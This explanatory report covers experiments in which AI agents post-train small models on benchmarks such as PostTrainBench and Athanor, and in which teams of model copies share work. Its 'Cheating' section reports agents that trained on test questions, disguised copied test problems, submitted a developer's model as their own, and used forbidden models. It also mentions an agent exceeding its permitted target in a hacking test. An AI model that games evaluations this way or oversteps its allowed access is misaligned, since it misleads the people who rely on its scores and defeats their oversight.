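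Training on the most common answer from copies of a single general model can remove occasional slips, but the copies have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues' five multiplication models were more useful because the researchers had trained each one separately.

### When the student is stronger to begin with

A student can also outperform its teacher because it was already the more capable model. To study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. The answers were often wrong, but GPT-4 still did better than the model that supplied them.

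To measure how much better, they also trained GPT-4 on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On a set of 22 language tasks, the student recovered roughly that share. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident when it disagreed with its supervisor raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

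GPT-4 had learned the relevant skills in its original training, and the weak model's answers mainly indicated which of them to use. The variant therefore beat its supervisor without gaining a new ability. Its limit was GPT-4's own performance with better supervision, and it usually stayed below that.

The result is still useful for a general model with specialised helpers, because it means a small specialist can help train a much larger model even if the specialist makes mistakes. The specialist's quality does matter, though. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the strong model's performance that depend on how accurate the weak model is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns that training for too long makes the strong model copy the weak one's errors.

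### Model collapse

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also make it steadily worse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the two best-known studies. Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that generative models lose quality or variety when each generation trains without enough fresh real data. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that rare material disappears first and that later models drift towards poor approximations of the original.

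Rare material is easily lost because a sample may leave it out by chance. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a model's output, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample will not learn to use the word, and neither will any model trained on its output. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in a simple model of the process, the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. Common words can therefore last a very long time, and a model could do well on ordinary tests while losing specialist vocabulary.

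Keeping the original data largely prevents model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a series of models tended to collapse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the original data instead, the models didn't collapse, and this held across a range of model sizes and types. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues prove for a simplified language model that training only on generated text always ends in collapse, and they estimate how much generated text a mixture can safely contain. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that keeping the original data puts a limit on the error. Later models can still be worse than the first within that limit, so avoiding collapse doesn't mean that the models improve.

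The theorems describe models that imitate unselected output, so they are consistent with AlphaZero, which kept improving while training entirely on games it had generated. AlphaZero imitated moves that a search had improved and learned from the results of real games. Costello and colleagues also replaced all their training data in every round, and their models improved because they kept only solutions with correct answers. They contrast this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Training on output from the largest model, with 405 billion weights, improved the smaller ones, but the largest model got worse when it trained on its own output without a filter.

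A fixed general model that makes specialists can easily avoid this danger because its original weights are still available. Each new specialist can start from those weights instead of from the last specialist, as the adapters in Self-MoE do. A specialist may then lose things it doesn't need without passing the loss on to later ones. The danger returns if the general model's developers train its successor on what the specialists write.

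## Experiments in which an AI agent builds or trains another model

Even when a model wrote its own training material, researchers wrote the training code and decided when to stop. Since early 2026, several groups have measured how well AI agents do this work themselves, usually by giving an agent a small open model, some computing power and a deadline.

Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning and any other steps after the first and most expensive stage of training. The agent is usually a large general model from one company and the base model a small one from another, so the agent is not training a copy of itself.

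### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) pairs four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program).

For each of the 28 pairs, the agent has ten hours on one H100, a chip that rents for about $3 an hour. It can search the internet and run the test at any time, but it gets no training data or starter code. It is not allowed to train on the test's questions, change the scoring script or submit a different model. Another language model checks the code from each run for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

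In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove functions that also appear in the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the calls to Opus cost $4.62.

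The overall score is a weighted average. Test $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average for the assistants that the developers themselves made from them. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the original study.

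| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Variants trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
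| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

### How much of the gain is format

Opus 4.6 tripled the average score, but much of the gain came from getting the small models to answer in a format the scoring script could read. Each question on the science test has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The base models scored only 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the right format. After training they scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing. That increase accounts for roughly a quarter of the whole improvement.

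As a further check, Rank and colleagues tested the base models without any training (second column of the table). They put worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, which base models have not learned. This raised the average to 18.1%, two-thirds of the way to Opus's result. Function calling accounts for the rest of the gap. On the other six tests combined, the prompted base models did slightly better than the variants that Opus had spent up to ten hours training.

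Rank and colleagues kept the prompts fixed so that an agent could raise scores only through training. They also expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following. The gain from 7.5% to 23.2% is real within the benchmark's rules, but most of it was not worth a training run for someone who could write a better prompt instead. The exceptions are function calling, where examples in the prompt left the score near zero, and the Gemma programming run, where Gemma solved only 0.5% of the problems with examples in its prompt.

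### Narrow wins over the developers' versions

In three of the 28 pairs, an agent's variant outscored the version that the model's developer had released. The largest lead was in function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89%, against 67% for Google's version. A SmolLM3 variant scored 91% in function calling, against 84% for the developer's version. On the science test, a Gemma variant scored 33%, against 31% for Google's version.

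The agent trained its variant for a single test, while Google had trained its own version for conversation, many languages, safety and much else. The variant may well be worse than Google's version at nearly everything except function calling. Nobody measured what it lost, but judging by the specialists in the last section, the losses could be large.

The 89% also comes from an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, that repeatedly trained on this test's questions. The public dataset for the function-calling test has a section that is labelled "train" but contains the test questions, and the agent used it. Across the agent's 12 function-calling runs, the judge found violations with three of the four base models. Its average on the test was only 30.8%, as one would expect if most of its runs had reverted to the base score.

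Later results make a score of this size more believable. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system built to do well on PostTrainBench, reports that the system's own function-calling variants average 92% and those trained by GPT-5.6 Sol average 94%, compared with 85% for the developers' versions.

### Cheating

Rank and colleagues audited a larger set of agents and found that five of them had used forbidden data or models, in 23 cases altogether. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a small Qwen model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot.

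Some of the violations may have happened because the agent lost track of the rules. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use a paid OpenAI model only for scoring. Two and a half hours into one run, it noted in its written reasoning that generating training data with this model was against the rules. After about seven hours and a series of failures, it generated training data with the model anyway. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in its context.

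Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a worrying link between ability and cheating, but the evidence for a general link is thin because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations. Newer models may also behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of trials on an impossible hacking task, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measures respect for boundaries in hacking and gives little indication of what Astra would do with a carelessly labelled dataset.

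An agent that trains a variant on the test's answers gives it a high score but no new ability, and nobody can tell this from the score alone. A general model that trained specialists for its own use could make the same mistake, with no outside judge to find it.

### Newer agents

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. On the same 28 pairs, *TrainExplorer* lists Opus 4.8 at 32.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2%. The TrainExplorer system scored 39.0% using GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 31.7% when run through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents.

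Format no longer explains most of the gain. TrainExplorer's variants solved 78% of the school mathematics problems and 59% of the programming problems, compared with 45% and 31.5% for the base models with examples in the prompt. The variants scored higher on all seven tests, and about two-thirds of their overall lead came from tests other than function calling.

The newest agents have been tested on a revised version of the benchmark, PostTrainBench v1.2. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard in early November 2026 for one of the starting models, Qwen3-4B. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the base model and the developer's version each agent closed.

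| Maker | Score of its variants | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.5 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.5 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.8 | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.8 | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 | 83% |
| Qwen's developers | 61.2 | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with TrainExplorer's 39.0% because the revised version leaves out function calling, and because Qwen3-4B is the strongest of the four original base models. Applying the new weights to the older results for Qwen3-4B with examples in its prompt gives about 31%. This estimate is rough because the scoring of some tests may have changed, but it suggests that a good prompt could supply about 40% of Fable 5.1's gain and that the rest needed training.

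Fable 5.1's variants beat the developer's version in creative writing, health advice and programming. They were far behind in competition mathematics, scoring 25% against 53% for the developer's version. Models usually need long training to learn long mathematical reasoning, so a ten-hour limit probably hurts most in mathematics.

The software around the maker can matter as much as the maker. Opus 5 scored 39.9% in Claude Code and 50.2% in a research system called Locus. About half of the difference comes from the programming test, where the Claude Code score matches the base model's to two decimal places. Repeated disqualified or failed runs would produce such a match, so the lower figure may be a poor measure of how well Opus 5 can train a model.

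### What the agents try

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a 2026 analysis, examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. In 438 of them, about a third, the agent never started training. The other 900 contained 5,111 training experiments, an average of between five and six per run. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the findings, the agents could repeatedly repair their code and retrain, but they rarely changed their initial strategy when the results were poor.

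That strategy was nearly always supervised fine-tuning. In the original study, only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Supervised training also dominated in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a Microsoft benchmark that tests whether agents can set up reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced the best final model on only one of its tasks, a text game about household chores.

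This preference is reasonable when the starting model almost never succeeds, because reinforcement learning then has little to reward. But it means that much of what the variants learned came from whoever wrote the datasets. Sometimes the maker wrote the examples itself. Opus 4.5, for instance, invented patients' questions and suitable answers to train Gemma on health advice, which is distillation from maker to variant.

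*TrainExplorer* tries to widen the search for training strategies. Before a run, a copy of GLM-5.2 consults a library of findings from more than 300 papers and lists possible strategies. Other copies then propose an experiment, carry it out and analyse the result. Each experiment changes only one part of the training procedure, so the analysis can attribute a change in the score to that part. The system changed its training objective or data source from one experiment to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

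The library and planning stage and the rule about changing one part at a time both seem to help. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the library and planning stage and 34.2% without the rule. The system improved on plain Claude Code without changing GLM-5.2's weights and within the same ten hours of GPU time. The specialised copies may have used more tokens, so total compute may not have been equal.

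### From specialists to one general assistant

PostTrainBench makes an agent's job easier by requiring each variant to do only one thing and letting the agent check its progress on the actual test. If an agent tries many versions and submits the best one, its score will reflect some luck as well as real improvement. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds more than three percentage points. TrainExplorer tests its chosen model three more times, which averages out chance variation in the answers, but it uses the same questions it used to choose the model.

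*MMPostTrainBench* (2026) deals with this by scoring the final models on separate questions. It also starts from a model with 30 billion weights that already follows instructions, so the model has less to gain from learning the expected format.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Athanor*. Four Opus 5.5 agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that did well on six tests. Each agent had eight GPUs and could read the others' notes and build on their models, but could not call a stronger model for help. A second set of tests, covering the same six abilities with different questions, stayed hidden until the end, and the agents did not know it existed.

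| Model | Six tests the agents could use | Six hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' final model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| The developer's version (July 2025) | 66.5 | 47.9 |

After 104 hours, the agents' model had matched the developer's version. Its leads of 0.8 and 0.3 points are too small to count as a win, and the developer's version was ahead by 0.3 points with the settings the agents worked under. The hidden tests are stronger evidence than the visible ones, because a model merely tuned to the visible tests should have fallen behind the developer's version on the hidden ones.

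The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They fine-tuned on public examples of written-out reasoning, applied reinforcement learning with a small modification introduced by one agent, and averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained. They also used their own best models as teachers for further rounds of training. The record lists 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations. All four agents settled on the same public data within an hour, and every alternative they tried later scored worse.

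The campaign cost about $12,000, including the cost of running the agents, and used about 3,300 GPU-hours, whereas one PostTrainBench run uses ten. The extra time and better tools probably explain much of the difference between this result and Opus 5.5's scores on PostTrainBench, though the two sets of tests differ.

The ban on teacher models was less strict than it sounds, because stronger models had written much of the public data. Qwen's developer similarly used its large models to teach its small ones. The agents contributed by finding the data, deciding the order of training and noticing when something had gone wrong. They were good at catching examples that were too long, too easy or badly formatted, but seldom checked whether the answers were correct.

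### Variants against their makers

All these scores compare a variant with its starting model or with the developer's version. The PostTrainBench papers don't give the makers' own scores on the seven tests, so they don't show whether a variant can outdo its *maker*. A rough comparison is possible for science questions because OpenAI lists several makers' results on GPQA Diamond, a smaller and stricter selection from the same collection of questions.

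| Maker | Its own score, GPQA Diamond | Its Qwen3-4B variants, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 30.7% |

The agents that made the variants score more than 50 points higher than the variants do, a gap far too large to come from the choice of questions. The variants gained very little of the agents' knowledge of science, and a model with four billion weights could probably not have held most of it. Even the developer's version of Qwen3-4B scores only 44.6%.

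The same comparison is not possible for health advice, because Astra and its variants were tested on different questions. Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, and its variants scored 43.1% on health advice in PostTrainBench. A variant is most likely to equal or beat its maker at function calling, where variants scored above 90%, but confirming this would require the makers' scores on the same questions.

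A variant that is weaker than its maker can still be useful if it is good enough and much cheaper to run. Opus 4.5's programming run with Gemma cost about $33, which would buy about 660 answers of 1,000 tokens each from GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens. A small variant that handled a task well and cost almost nothing to run would therefore recover its training cost after about 660 uses. But the Gemma variant solved only 37% of its problems, and its wrong answers may be worth nothing.

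In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that within two years AI models would be able to pick an objective, find an open model and improve it for that purpose without help. The agents in PostTrainBench already do most of this, but the benchmark gives them a ready-made test for measuring their progress, which they would often lack elsewhere.

### Training a better maker

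A developer can also specialise the model that does the training. Zheng and colleagues collected 350 complete records of agents training small models on a wide range of tasks. They kept only records without rule violations in which the trained model had closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. They then fine-tuned the general model GLM-5.3 on these records and tested it on PostTrainBench v1.2 with Qwen3-4B.

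A successful record can still contain bad decisions, such as choosing a poor dataset and wasting an hour on it. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3 itself judge each decision three times and took the majority verdict. About 7.6% of the decisions failed. During fine-tuning, the model saw the whole record but learned to reproduce only the good parts. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, training minimises

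$$-\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 in messages where every decision passed and 0 elsewhere. A single bad decision rules out its whole message, so the mask removed about a quarter of the text.

| Maker | Score of its Qwen3-4B variants |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the complete records | 45.6 |
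| Fine-tuned on steps rated important | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned on good decisions only | 48.2 |

On this test, the fine-tuned GLM-5.3 was a slightly better maker than Opus 5.5, which scored 47.8%. Most of the gain came from training on the records themselves, and filtering them by quality added another 2.6 points. Filtering them by how important each step was left about as much text as filtering by quality, but did worse than no filtering.

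The records included material related to the programming test, but this hardly affects the result, because programming contributed only half a point of the 11.7-point gain. Health advice contributed over five points and competition mathematics three points.

In this experiment, a fine-tuned variant of a general model was better than the original at making other variants. This step would have to repeat for the improvement to compound, but the experiment stopped after one round. The improved GLM-5.3 trained a model with four billion weights. Training a better GLM-5.3 would take far more computing power, much harder tests, and new records to learn from, the best of which might have to come from stronger agents.

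### New networks and directly written weights

Agents can also build new narrow models. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. For each competition, the agent writes code to train a model, and the benchmark compares the result with those of the human entrants. Rank and colleagues cite work in which agents with elaborate supporting software did well enough to earn a medal in up to 47% of the competitions, though that figure predates the strongest current models.

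A competition of this kind shows more clearly than PostTrainBench the benefit of building a model. The dataset may be far too large for the agent's context, in which case the agent could not learn the patterns by reading it. A small network can learn from all of the data and then make thousands of predictions with very little compute. The competition's hidden answers provide an exact check on those predictions.

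Agents have had more trouble improving how language models are trained from scratch. One benchmark gives them the record of a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents in 2025 recovered only 46% of the speed-up people achieved, even with hints about how people had done it.

Program-as-Weights is one of two other projects in which a model writes weights directly instead of running a training job. A model with 4 billion weights writes adapters for a model with 0.6 billion. With such an adapter, the small model matches a prompted model with 32 billion weights. Because this comparison is with a third model, it doesn't settle whether the adapted model outperforms the one that wrote its adapter. The result does show that one model can give another a specialised skill in a form that needs very little compute to run.

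In November 2026, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra changed 131,072 of them, about one in 6,000, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly, so the edit mainly let it finish problems it could already solve. On Gemma 3 270M, which is about a third of the size, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%, as would be expected if that model had little mathematical ability to begin with.

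## Experiments with teams of copies that share the same weights

Training a variant takes data, hours of computing and often several failed attempts. A copy needs only a prompt, but it has the same weights as the model that created it, so any gain has to come from how the copies divide the work.

A new copy starts with an empty context, which helps because models tend to perform worse as their context fills up. Copies can work in parallel, which saves time but not computation. When several copies answer the same question, a vote or a check by another copy can remove some mistakes. Developers can also assign roles, such as tester or editor, in the hope that each copy will do its own part better. A prompt can in principle hold any program, but this doesn't establish whether a prompt like "you are an expert tester" is useful.

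A team of ten copies working for an hour uses about as many tokens as one copy working for ten hours. A team's win over a single copy is therefore weak evidence that teamwork helps, unless the single copy was allowed as many tokens as the whole team.

### Copies that read pieces of a long text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested models on texts of up to 11 million tokens, about 40 times what fits in GPT-5's context. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, and that code can call another model on any part. For example, a loop could send each of 5,000 lines to a separate call and store the answers. The main model receives only a short excerpt of what the code prints, so its context stays nearly empty.

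*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of system as a stack. Each call puts a new text on top, the running copy reads only that text, and only its answer goes back to the level below.

Zhang and colleagues used four tests. One has questions about large collections of code, and another has questions that require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries.

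| System | Code | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with the Python session, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, with calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder with the Python session, no calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| The same, with calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

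On the code and document tests, nearly all of the gain came from the Python session. GPT-5 could not fit the documents into its context, but it answered 88% of the questions once it could search them with code, and calling other models added only three percentage points. The calls mattered more for OOLONG, because code can search for keywords but judging what a line means requires a model.

The comparison with and without calls is close to the one this report needs, because the costs were similar. With GPT-5, the average cost per question was $0.43 with calls and $0.37 without on OOLONG, and $0.33 with calls and $0.69 without on OOLONG-Pairs. The calls roughly doubled the cost only on the document test.

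However, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so its helpers were not copies. This also helps to explain the low cost. Qwen3-Coder apparently did call itself. The calls raised its scores on the two OOLONG tests by about five points each and lowered its score on code by ten. OOLONG has 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs has 20, so a five-point difference could easily be luck. The study therefore provides fairly weak evidence that identical copies, rather than the Python session, improve results.

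Letting the called models make further calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0 but did not help Qwen3-Coder there. Qwen3-Coder made more syntax errors in its code, and each extra level of calls added another point where those errors could make the answer wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many linked parts. The model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the Python session and calls, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints on how to split the problems. With the session and calls but no hints, its chess score rose from 37% to 93%, while its mathematics score fell from 26% to 6%. Running code probably explains much of the improvement in chess, but the researchers report no result with code and without calls to confirm this. The fall in mathematics suggests that dividing a problem badly can greatly reduce a model's score.

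### A million steps without an error

A long task can also defeat a model that finds every step easy. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

and its chance over a million steps is effectively zero. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution themselves usually managed five or six disks and then failed.

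MAKER gives each move to fresh copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. A copy receives the strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results, which the system passes on. The system keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct move wins the vote with probability

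$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $p=0.999$, this gives the following chances of finishing without an error.

| Lead required ($k$) | Average samples per step | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 37% | effectively 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | 3.0 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

By the same formula, three complete attempts at the 1,000-step task use as much compute as one attempt with a three-vote lead at every step. At least one of the three would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify which one. Voting at each step succeeds much more often because it removes mistakes before later steps build on them. It also works for less accurate models. If each copy were right only 90% of the time, an eight-vote lead, which takes about ten samples per step, would still give a 98% chance of finishing the whole puzzle.

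MAKER used a lead of three and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The calculation depends on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose that on one unusual step each copy gives the same wrong move 60% of the time. A single copy would be right 40% of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three would be right only 23% of the time. Five such steps among the million would reduce the chance of finishing to less than one in a thousand. Voting therefore corrects nearly all occasional slips, but makes failure more likely when most copies share a misconception.

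Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging, but a sample of 1% of the steps could easily miss a few bad ones. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting before any move had a large enough lead, so the steps were not quite equally difficult.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter answers, apparently because the copy had become confused and was repeating itself. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

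MAKER solved a puzzle that GPT-4.1-mini had no realistic chance of solving by itself if it had to write out every move. But the researchers acknowledge that they supplied the strategy and that a program of a few lines also solves the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find one. The million calls achieved nothing that a model allowed to write and run code couldn't. MAKER would be more useful for long tasks in which each step needs some judgement that code can't supply, provided that someone can divide the task into steps on which the model's most common answer is right.

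### Teams that search in parallel

Searching is easier to divide, since copies can look in different places at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead model, Claude Opus 4, plans an investigation and sends several copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 to do parts of it. On an internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%, for example. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed.

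The team also used many more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

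If the same holds for the separate internal test, a single agent with the team's token budget would close much of the gap, provided it could use the tokens effectively. It may not be able to, because its context fills up with old search results. In that case, a team is a useful, practical way to apply more tokens to a question, but its results aren't evidence that four copies do better than one copy that works effectively for four times as long.

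A result from October 2026 has the same limitation. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a body of code, whereas a team consistently found 66. One agent plausibly can't read a big codebase carefully in one go, but 20 separate runs of one agent, each on a different part of the code, might have done as well as the team. The report also gives no costs.

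Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones counted. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a section of code the researchers had chosen.

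With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million, while the coordinated agents found 266 using 27 million, or about ten per million. However, about half of the 266 were in parts of the projects where the independent agents had not been told to look. For the parts that both groups covered, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

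So the team's advantage at equal cost came mostly from choosing where to search, and an independent agent with the same freedom might have chosen well too. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, which is why Anthropic calls them largely complementary, but the independent agents found only 21 in total and would have added just nine to the coordinated team's 266. The choice of model mattered much more than adding independent agents, as a coordinated team of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

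### When copies depend on each other

Dividing work among copies also divides the information, and the copies do not always combine it well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent showed which option was right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

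So the copies could solve the problem, but lost that ability when they split up. Some never mentioned the decisive fact, and others mentioned it but gave way to the majority. When a problem fits in one context, a team like this does worse than a single copy and costs more to run. A text of 11 million tokens has to be split, and then what matters is how little the copies need to tell each other. They need almost no discussion if each call just returns one label for one line.

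Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a fantasy browser game. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the final program. With 80 agents, the Opus 4.6 team proposed 980 changes and the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

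This experiment also tested role instructions. Some prompts only told the agents to form groups and cooperate. Others listed the groups to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, or made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. But every game was bad, with baffling controls and a speed unsuited to human players, so the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit from role instructions.

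Instructions about how to divide a task seem to help more than job titles. Zhang and colleagues found that examples of a well-divided task greatly improved GPT-5's results on OOLONG, even when the examples were unrelated to the question. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One copy then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers got better results by having the lead agent give each copy an objective, a format for its answer and clear limits to its task.

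A single agent can also benefit from better instructions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use teams of agents where one would do better, and describes groups that spent months on elaborate designs before discovering what better prompting of a single agent could achieve.

Copies with identical weights tend to make the same choices, a problem human teams have to a lesser degree. When 30 copies started work on the game at the same moment, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. When another team was asked to make something impressive, over half of the copies built either a compiler or a program for rendering realistic images, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Such copies are good at dividing up a list of places to search but less good at producing varied ideas.

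Some of these problems may be due to training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed out that many teams relied on elaborate prompts and predicted that this wouldn't last. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Noam Brown of OpenAI has since said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Copies of a model trained this way still share one set of weights, but those weights include some skill at teamwork, so a comparison between one agent and many could come out differently.

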